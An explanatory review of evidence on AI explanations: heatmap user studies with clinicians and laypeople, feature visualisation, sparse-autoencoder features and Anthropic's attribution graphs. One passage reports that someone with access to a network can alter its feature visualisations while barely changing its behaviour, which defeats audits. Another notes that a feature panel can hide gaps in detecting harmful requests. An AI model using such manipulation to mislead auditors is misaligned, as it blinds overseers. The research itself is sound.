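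Results could differ even within one task. In three experiments by Julien Colin and colleagues, people tried to predict a network's answers. Heatmaps helped when the network had a bias, and when people had to learn how it distinguished two similar kinds of leaf. They did not help people predict when it would confuse two similar species of fox. Müller suggests that this was because the heatmaps looked almost the same for right and wrong answers. A heatmap can show that a fox's head affected the score, but not why the network chose the wrong species.

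Heatmaps rarely helped people when they had to classify images themselves. They did not improve people's guesses about the ages of faces, perhaps because people already know where to look for wrinkles but not how to estimate age from them. They also did not help experts classify sonar images of mines, and they usually did not help doctors read medical images.

Teaching was an exception, as people who saw heatmaps as feedback while learning to distinguish similar categories did better in a later test. One kind of heatmap also helped experienced chess players choose their moves, although two others made them play worse by highlighting too many positions or too few. In these tasks people needed to know where to look, which a heatmap shows.

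Heatmaps tended to help with tasks about the AI when the network was wrong, and with tasks about the image when the network was right. A developer looking for faults can learn from a heatmap that highlights the background. A doctor making a diagnosis can benefit from a heatmap that highlights real disease, but may also follow a wrong one. Sayres and colleagues found that heatmaps made doctors more accurate when a disease was present, but also led them to diagnose disease in normal images.

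In several of the studies, heatmaps made people agree with the network more often without making them more accurate. Cau and colleagues found that people agreed more with predictions the network was unsure of and less with those it was confident about, which is the opposite of what they should do.

The choice of heatmap method made less difference than Müller expected. Chu, Roy and Andreas found that people judged ages equally well with normal heatmaps and with deliberately distorted ones, so they were probably getting little from the normal ones. The method did matter in some experiments. In one by Achtibat and colleagues, Grad-CAM helped people tell whether a network relied on an unintended feature, while people using Integrated Gradients did no better than chance. A heatmap's accuracy seems to matter more when people have to find something. In an experiment on quality inspection, people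 did worse with misplaced highlights than with no highlights.

These counts are only a rough guide. Müller did not exclude weak studies, and only about half of the studies reported any statistical analysis. At least 62 per cent used laypeople, mostly recruited online, while 9 per cent used experts in the subject of the images. A small effect in one condition also counts the same as a large effect in every condition.

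### A biased model and 457 clinicians

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps let clinicians do this.

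The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They reviewed cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they estimated the likelihood that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition).

Participants each assessed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps over the X-rays. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

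Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so heatmaps might have prevented more than half of the loss in accuracy or made it slightly worse. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. With the standard model, the difference was only 1.5 points, and the confidence intervals with and without heatmaps overlap so much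 that it could easily be chance.

The heatmaps seem to have been faithful. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour's reason is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. The clinicians were also asked to diagnose patients rather than audit a program. A developer who saw bones highlighted in many pneumonia heatmaps would probably have become suspicious.

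Higher accuracy with a good model would not by itself prove that heatmaps help people judge predictions. Suppose a program is right about 80 patients out of 100, and heatmaps persuade a doctor to accept an additional one in twenty of its answers, whether right or wrong. She then accepts four more right answers and one more wrong one. If she would otherwise have misdiagnosed those four patients and diagnosed the fifth correctly, her accuracy rises by three points, although she has become no better at telling good predictions from bad. To detect this, a study has to include enough wrong predictions and report the results for them separately, as Jabbour and colleagues did for the biased models.

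Wrong AI suggestions can make radiologists much less accurate, even without heatmaps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80 to 20 per cent for inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent for very experienced ones.

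*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger experiment, also on mammograms, by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues. They found that heatmaps did not make the 92 radiologists in the study rely less on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical information. They had designed the heatmaps by hand, so the result does not depend on the faults of any particular heatmap method.

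Another approach is selective prediction, in which a program withholds the predictions it is least sure of. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on hospital clinicians, again with patients in acute respiratory failure. Selective prediction reduced the harm from overreliance overall, but the clinicians missed more diagnoses.

### What clinicians think and what they do

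Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations for medical images. Nearly half were from 2025, and 37 used attribution methods, which mostly produce heatmaps. The table covers studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
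| Diagnosis and decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against following wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The figures for diagnosis, which are almost as good as those for trust, probably overstate what explanations add, because some studies compare clinicians who have both AI and explanations with clinicians who have neither. One study that Ud Din and colleagues count as positive had 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, first alone, then with a program's prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 to 88.5 per cent. Most of the improvement came with the prediction, and the further gain with the heatmap was not statistically significant. When the heatmap led surgeons to change their minds, 31 per cent of the changes were wrong.

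*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a better result for Grad-CAM. Three radiologists read 912 images without heatmaps and then again with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and reading time fell by about a quarter. But because the heatmaps always came second, some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same images again. Letting half of the radiologists start with the heatmaps would have helped to separate the two effects.

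More detailed explanations can also lead to worse decisions. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer program, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians found the more detailed versions harder to understand, did not trust the program more, and made less accurate diagnoses.

The median study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues had ten clinicians, and eight of the 51 studies had a low risk of bias. Many measured clinicians' opinions rather than their diagnoses, and the two can differ. For example, 27 ophthalmologists in one study often overestimated how well they understood a program's outputs.

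Recent papers still offer opinions as evidence that an explanation works. *A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer’s Disease* reports a "100% trust score" from five doctors, although four trusted the program only conditionally and wanted further clarification. Clinicians rated the heatmaps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray program, an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility, but they saw only images the program had classified correctly. Their ratings therefore cannot show whether the heatmaps would help anyone notice a mistake.

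People's opinions of heatmaps matter for some purposes, since clinicians will not use a tool they find confusing. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, changed how they trained a network so that its heatmaps became less speckled, and 65 people rated the new maps as more sufficient and trustworthy. That is useful to know if the old maps were putting people off. Another experiment would be needed to find out whether people trusted the network more when it was right than when it was wrong.

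### Finding a shortcut without being told

Developers usually do not know which shortcut a network has learned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022) tested whether explanations help people discover a shortcut that nobody has mentioned. They trained networks on pictures with one of three shortcuts: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that each network had learned its shortcut, they added it to new pictures. This changed the network's answer to the class associated with the shortcut more than 85 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for networks trained without a shortcut.

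They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend networks that identify dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only one of the two groups knew about the possible shortcuts.

Some people saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Others saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a named feature, such as stripes, affects the prediction of a class. Others saw the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median recommendations.

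| What people saw | Sound network, not told | Flawed network, not told | Sound network, told | Flawed network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues consider the heatmaps ineffective, because a median rating of 3 is not a rejection. Müller counts the same experiment as a benefit, because people with heatmaps rated the flawed networks lower than the sound ones and the control group did not. Both readings fit the results. A one-point difference might help a developer choose between two networks, but it would not protect a hospital relying on someone to reject the flawed one.

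Only people who knew about the shortcuts and saw concept scores tended to reject the flawed networks. However, a score can be calculated only for a concept that someone has already thought of, such as stripes.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps by computer. The methods could highlight a visible tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted the tag when the network did not. Clark and colleagues later found much the same with watermarks. None of the methods reliably revealed that a network relied on a blurred background. A developer could therefore suspect a tag that the network ignores and miss its reliance on blur.

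*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a new way of scoring explanations to argue that some may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts after all. But a computer may be able to detect differences that a person would miss between the heatmaps of a sound network and those of a flawed one.

Unlike most participants in such experiments, experienced developers can test a suspicion by changing the pictures or retraining the network. But in interviews that Müller reviewed, some developers stopped too early, settling on an apparent problem after a few heatmaps without looking for others.

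### Experts, trainees and laypeople

Few studies have compared heatmaps across audiences. In one that did, Famiglini and colleagues had radiologists diagnose bone fractures with different versions of a heatmap. The more expert readers benefited more from fine detail, while the less expert ones did better with the usual heatmap colours than with a scheme that used red and blue to show whether a fracture was present. The study had only 16 readers, so the pattern needs confirming, but it suggests that one design may not suit a whole department.

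Clinicians may also prefer a few marked points to a full heatmap. In *Co-Annotator* (2026), trainee eye doctors used a program that highlights possible signs of macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. They accepted the heatmaps most readily as suggestions, and asked for "2 or 3 main points of interest" instead of a coloured overlay. *Co-Annotator* recommends labelling each point with the suspected abnormality, which colours alone cannot identify, and the program's confidence in that finding.

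Others reject heatmaps. Seven radiologists assessed five heatmaps for *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, and none agreed that the maps were specific. One commented, "Not reliable: I disagree with what the AI is highlighting." The radiologist might have spotted a fault in the heatmap or in the network, but the heatmap alone could not show which.

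The closest evidence about patients comes from an experiment by Mertes and colleagues with 118 people without medical training, which Ud Din and colleagues rate as the most rigorous in their review. It compared LIME and LRP heatmaps with counterfactual images, which alter a picture just enough to change the program's prediction. People understood the counterfactual images better and trusted them more. This may be because they could see what the program treated as a sign of disease, as well as where it was. But the participants were trying to understand the program, whereas a patient mainly wants to know whether the diagnosis is right.

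### Three methods and three kinds of measurement

If a calculated score could predict which heatmaps help people, researchers would need far fewer experiments. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested whether a score can do this by comparing Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME on what people thought of them, what people could do with them, and how well they scored on mathematical measures.

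The participants were 166 graduates in information and communication technology, and each saw heatmaps from one method. For each of 12 kinds of object, they looked at three pictures with heatmaps and estimated what percentage of such pictures the network would classify correctly. They then predicted whether the network would classify six more pictures correctly.

Kares and colleagues also calculated seven scores for the heatmaps. One, called deletion, blacks out the pixels in order of importance and measures how the network's probability for the class falls. Another, called insertion, starts from a blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order. A third measures how much of the heatmap lies inside a box that people drew around the object. The rest measure other aspects of faithfulness, how concise a heatmap is, and how much it changes when the picture changes slightly.

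| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the heatmaps, out of 5 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
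| Share of the heatmap inside the box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the methods. People estimated the network's accuracy best with Grad-CAM, and predicted its mistakes better with Grad-CAM than with LIME. But Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven scores, Grad-CAM on two and LIME on one. A researcher who relied only on these scores would probably have chosen Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original randomisation tests.

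The participants' confidence was a poor guide too. After the instructions and two examples, 96 per cent agreed that they understood well how to evaluate a network with heatmaps. Participants then got 37 to 40 per cent of their predictions wrong, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. People did better with Grad-CAM than with LIME, but the experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it does not show whether any of the heatmaps helped.

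Kares and colleagues then checked whether people were better at judging the network's accuracy when a heatmap had better scores. They made 21 comparisons, one for each combination of score and method. Twelve were statistically significant, but in seven of those a better score went with worse judgements. For example, people did better with LIME and Grad-CAM heatmaps that were more sensitive to small changes in the picture, although researchers usually count this sensitivity as a flaw. Deletion and the share inside the box were the two scores that most often improved along with people's judgements, but neither did so for all three methods.

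These comparisons rest on only 12 kinds of object, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect. The display may also have favoured Grad-CAM, which laid its colours over a clearly visible picture. LIME left the original only faintly visible, and Guided Backpropagation did not include it. Everyone could see the original above the heatmap, but people using Grad-CAM did not have to match the two in their heads. A score calculated from the heatmap's numbers would not reflect this difference, which might matter more to users than the method itself.

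Müller likewise found that calculated scores typically disagreed with the results of user studies. So for heatmaps, the scores mostly lack the support from human experiments that Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for. The scores can still be useful for other purposes. Deletion, for instance, tests whether the highlighted pixels affect the network, which a developer may need to know regardless of how other people interpret the heatmap.

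### Comparing heatmaps with a radiologist's outline

Medical researchers often score a heatmap by how well it matches an area outlined by an expert. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports on a 2022 study of this kind led by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the developers of CheXNet. The team applied seven heatmap methods to networks that detect ten findings on chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs. Two experienced radiologists outlined the findings, and three other radiologists did the same to show how closely people agree.

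All seven methods did worse than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM came closest, but its overlap with the expert outlines was on average 24 per cent lower than the second group's. The gap was largest for small findings and those with complicated shapes, which is not surprising because Grad-CAM stretches a coarse grid over the whole image. Grad-CAM also matched the outlines better when the network was more confident, so a doctor may get less accurate heatmaps when the network is less sure.

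Rajpurkar and colleagues concluded that heatmaps are not reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. Their results support this for anyone who expects a heatmap to mark the disease. They don't show whether the heatmaps misrepresented the networks, because the overlap depends on both the heatmap and the network. Suppose an X-ray shows a cloudy patch in one lung and a hospital's marker in the corner:

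| Heatmap | Network relies on the patch | Network relies on the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | High overlap | Low overlap |
| Highlights anything unusual in the lungs | High overlap | High overlap |
| Random speckles | Low overlap | Low overlap |

A heatmap with low overlap could be useless, or it could have correctly exposed a shortcut. High overlap could come from a faithful heatmap of a good network or a misleading heatmap of a bad one.

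Even a good network may use only part of the area a radiologist outlines. If the outlined area covers 1,000 pixels and the network responds only to 250 of them along the edge, a perfectly faithful heatmap will highlight those 250. The heatmap will look poor because it covers only a quarter of the area.

Researchers still use this measure. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026), which presents a chest X-ray program designed to be self-explaining, compares the program's maps with those from Grad-CAM and two related methods, using the expert outlines from Rajpurkar's team. This is reasonable if the aim is to help a radiologist find disease, because a map that reliably marks a small diseased patch could be useful even if the network did not use that patch for its score.

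## What can pictures of a network's inner parts show?

A heatmap describes one prediction about one image. A developer who wants to know what a network has learned in general can study its units, which are the neurons or channels inside it. A channel is a set of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image. If one unit in a chest X-ray network responded to cloudy lungs and another to the hospital's marker, the developer would know about both before looking at any patient's score. Pictures of units are mainly for developers and researchers, because the radiologist, the patient and the regulator are unlikely to ask about units.

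### Growing an image from noise

Feature visualisation makes a synthetic image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Training changes a network's weights to suit the images, whereas feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image:

1. Choose a unit, and call its activation a(x) for an image x.
2. Start with an image of random noise.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation, ∂a/∂xᵢ, for every pixel i.
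4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to each pixel, which raises the activation slightly.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used 2,560 repetitions for most of their pictures. The same procedure works for a whole channel or for the score of a class such as "dog".

In this plain form, the procedure fills the image with noise and fine repeating patterns, which activate the unit strongly but don't look like anything. Researchers therefore add constraints. They can blur the image a little at every step, although this also removes real edges. They can shift, rotate and resize it slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Or they can use a second model, trained on real pictures, to keep the result realistic. This gives the most convincing images, but a viewer may not be able to tell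 which parts came from the network and which from the second model.

Searching a collection of photographs for those that activate the unit most is simpler than making synthetic images, but Olah and colleagues argued that synthetic images have the advantage of separating what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it. Photographs of dogs' eyes, for example, nearly always include fur, so they can't show whether a unit responds to the eyes or the fur.

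A single synthetic image can mislead in the same way. One unit's image contained two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues generated several images for the unit, using a method that favoured differences between them, some had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges. They concluded that the unit responded mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, so they doubted that single neurons were always the right parts to study.

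Google Research's announcement, *Feature Visualization* (2017), published the same day as the article, claimed that the method could show what every neuron in the network detects. Olah and colleagues were more careful in the article, writing, "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding." They expected it to be useful in combination with other tools.

### Can people predict what a unit will do?

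If a picture shows what a unit responds to, people who have seen it should be able to predict the unit's response to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed people reference images for a unit, then two new photographs, and asked which one activated the unit strongly. The references were either synthetic images made by Olah's method or real photographs. Most displays included images that activated the unit very weakly as well as images that activated it very strongly.

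| Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| High and low activation, first experiment (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| High and low activation, second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One image with high activation, second experiment | about 65% | 73% |

Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the synthetic images helped. Photographs helped more, although Borowski and colleagues had included them only as a baseline. With photographs, people were also more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't.

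Testing people on photographs may have given the photographs an unfair advantage as explanations, but Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that explanations are meant to account for how networks treat real images. However, the test always paired an image at one extreme of activation with an image at the other, so someone could pass by noticing that all the strongly activating photographs contained dogs, without knowing whether the unit responded to fur or eyes.

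In a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested the claim about causes more directly. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. People had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more.

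The 323 crowdsourced participants were right about 67 per cent of the time with synthetic reference images, and 66 to 67 per cent of the time with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Without reference images, they were right 60 per cent of the time, the only figure that differed significantly from the others.

People can do better than chance without references because covering the main object in a photograph usually matters more than covering the sky. Zimmermann and colleagues found that always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time, as did always choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform area. People shown the synthetic images therefore did about four percentage points better than a simple rule that used no information about the unit.

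People did well on one unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but did little better than chance on most units. A large square is also imprecise, since it may cover both the eyes and the fur. Synthetic images might have had an advantage in finer tests, but these results give no evidence of one.

### Different routes to the same score

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues wanted a check for feature visualisation like the randomisation tests for heatmaps. They reasoned that if a synthetic image of a cat explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units throughout the network as photos of real cats do.

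They made synthetic images for the classes in the last layer, where it is known what each unit is supposed to detect. At every earlier layer, they measured how closely the activations for these images matched those for real images of the same class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two real images of that class, and 0 means as similar as real images of different classes.

Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored roughly 0, meaning that a synthetic cat was no more similar to real cats than a photograph of a pizza or an aeroplane was. The scores rose only in the last third. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since those layers detect edges and colours, and a synthetic image need not have natural colours. But the mismatch continued into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects.

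The network can therefore give a synthetic image and a photograph the same high score for "cat" while computing that score largely through different units. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the synthetic images do not explain how networks process natural ones. Their evidence is strongest for class scores, and they did not run the check on units in the middle of the network, for which researchers often make such pictures. They also used the same network as Olah, Borowski and Zimmermann, known as GoogLeNet or Inception-V1, so newer networks may behave differently.

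### Why a peak tells you so little

Feature visualisation looks for the peak of a function, the image with the highest activation. Knowing where a function peaks says almost nothing about its other values. Suppose a unit's activation depends only on how much fur and how many eyes an image contains, each measured from 0 to 1. Here are two possible units:

| Activation | No fur, no eyes | Fur and eyes | Fur, no eyes |
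|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 × fur + 0.1 × eyes | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 × fur + 0.9 × eyes | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Both units activate most for an image full of fur and eyes, and least for an image with neither, so a perfect feature visualisation would give the same two pictures for both. Yet an image with fur and no eyes activates one unit almost fully and the other hardly at all.

Geirhos and colleagues proved general versions of this. Someone who knows the images with the highest and lowest activation, and both values, can guess the midpoint for any new image and never be wrong by more than half the range. They showed that no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller maximum error, even if the function is known to be a neural network or to rise steadily with each input. The pictures can't even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the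 minimum.

Knowing that the function is convex doesn't help either. A function is convex if, along the straight line between any two inputs, it never rises above the line joining their values. Both units in the table are weighted sums, which are always convex. The guarantee does hold in very simple cases, such as a weighted sum with only one input, where the values at the two ends determine the whole line.

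Like the theorem about attributions by Bilodeau and colleagues, this one concerns the worst case. Borowski's participants did learn something from synthetic images, so real units are not as hard to interpret as the theorem allows. But the participants only had to tell extremes apart, and knowing a unit's peak is most useful for that task.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can change its feature visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images, so regulators should not rely on them to audit other people's models. They recommend using the pictures for exploration and confirming any findings with other methods. For example, if a synthetic image from a chest X-ray network seemed to contain a hospital's marker, the developer would have good reason to test the network on edited X-rays.

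### Weak examples and rebuilt images

Because many neurons respond to unrelated things, researchers now often look for better parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to describe a layer's activations, h, as a sum of patterns:

h ≈ b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

Each w is a fixed pattern of activations, b is a constant, and each z is the strength of one pattern for the current input. Training keeps nearly all the z values at zero, so only a few patterns are active at a time. Researchers call the patterns features and usually interpret each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

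Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, point out that two features can be active in almost the same places in the same images and still represent different things. One might represent whether a bird has a certain pattern on its feathers, and the other how dense the pattern is. To separate them, Gu and colleagues change the strength of one feature, zₖ, to γzₖ and rebuild the image from the result:

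h′ = h + (γ − 1)zₖwₖ

If γ is 0, the feature disappears, and if it is 2, the feature doubles. A viewer can compare the rebuilt images to see what changed.

Researchers tested different kinds of evidence about features from two vision models, using four collections of images. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, received the evidence and had to decide which of two similar new images activated the feature more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

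| Evidence about the feature | Correct, across the eight tests |
|---|---|
| A written description | 59–74% |
| Images with high activation | 61–75% |
| Images with high and low activation | 68–77% |
| Images with high and low activation, and rebuilt images | 69–76% |

Adding images that barely activated the unit improved scores in all eight tests, by up to seven points. This fits Borowski's finding that people tended to do better when they also saw such images. Adding the rebuilt images as well raised scores by less than two points in seven tests and slightly lowered the score in the eighth. Gu and colleagues used an AI judge throughout, so their results show which displays contain useful information, but people might use that information less well.

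### Panels of text

For language models, researchers usually display the short texts that activate a feature most strongly, with the relevant words marked. A researcher reads these texts and names the feature after what they have in common. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more elaborate panel for programs that sort articles by topic. The panel underlines each word in a colour that depends on the feature's activation, and plots how the predicted topic varies with that activation. Users can also type in their own text to see whether it activates the feature. This option matters most because the examples alone can be misleading.

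In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron can appear to detect different things depending on the dataset used to test it. They studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. Among sentences from a question-and-answer website, those that activated the neuron most asked what particular songs meant, so it appeared to detect song titles. With sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples were about historical events and began with dates. With sentences from novels, they described characters taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

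To find out how common this was, they gave annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how they had chosen the sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron. Others contained the top sentences for a random direction, which is an arbitrary weighted combination of all 768 neurons in the layer. The rest contained random sentences.

| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
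|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten at random | 29 | 14% |

Annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, so a clear theme in a panel is poor evidence that the neuron has a special role. The themes also changed with the source of the sentences. Across four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different themes.

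Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. Each collection covers only a narrow part of the language. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to be neighbours. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in a country may all be in one village and look alike, but we learn little from their style about what it means to be further north. Finally, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, since a set could contain more than one.

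Some directions did have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested pairs of neurons and words, and for about 2 per cent of the pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose in all four collections. This would almost never happen by chance. But a reader could not tell these pairs from the rest by looking at the top examples from one collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several collections.

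BERT's neurons are especially hard to interpret, and sparse autoencoders are supposed to provide cleaner features. But a panel of a feature's top examples shows only texts that activated it, not similar texts that should have but didn't. A feature whose top examples are all harmful requests might miss many other harmful requests, and a developer who used it to detect them would not learn this from the panel.

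Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fail to activate on texts similar to those that activate them. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated it and had the model write ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In one sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 model, 1,347 of the features they tested scored high on interpretability. Of these, 82 were activated by half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were activated by a fifth or fewer.

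The new texts might have been bad imitations, so people compared them with the originals without knowing where each text came from. The imitations were good. People judged 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83 per cent of the texts that did activate it.

Only 82 of the 1,347 features, about 6 per cent, were insensitive, though Tian and colleagues describe them as many. The true share could be higher, because they left out features that were rare or that stopped responding when they shortened the example texts, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled. Average sensitivity also fell as the autoencoders got larger, even though larger ones otherwise tend to have features that are easier to interpret.

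### Drawing the steps from prompt to answer

A panel describes one feature and does not show how features work together to produce an answer. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method intended to show this in a diagram called an attribution graph. Its nodes are features and words, and its arrows show how strongly one node affects another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one.

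They begin by training a replacement model, in which sparse features stand in for some of the original model's neurons. The replacement is only an approximation. In a test on prompts that a small language model completed correctly but not very confidently, the best replacement predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original half the time. For each prompt they study, they therefore add error nodes, which make up the difference between the two models but have no interpretation. They also copy the original model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, and hold it fixed.

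With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

arrow from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

A feature's total input is the sum of the arrows leading to it. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so software removes the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80 per cent of the behaviour the full graph accounted for. Researchers then name the remaining features, mostly from panels of examples, and group similar ones by hand.

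Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. When they asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". The graph showed a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seemed to use both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

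They treat such graphs as hypotheses and test them on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made the model name other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated features for "California" instead, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are much stronger evidence than the labels alone. If a misleading panel had led them to mislabel the "Texas" features, the swap would probably not have produced "Sacramento".

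A graph can also suggest something researchers did not expect. Lindsey and colleagues thought the model would choose rhymes only when it reached the end of a line. For one poem, the graph included features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active before the line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line, ending in "habit". They found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

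These successes are selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs showed only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They judged the insight themselves and made no blinded comparison to check whether they could have guessed the mechanisms without the graphs.

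Some failures follow from the method, which holds attention fixed. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", a language model will predict "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but can't show why the model picked out that word, because that depends on attention. For a multiple-choice question, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model had identified B as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs essentially useless in many such cases.

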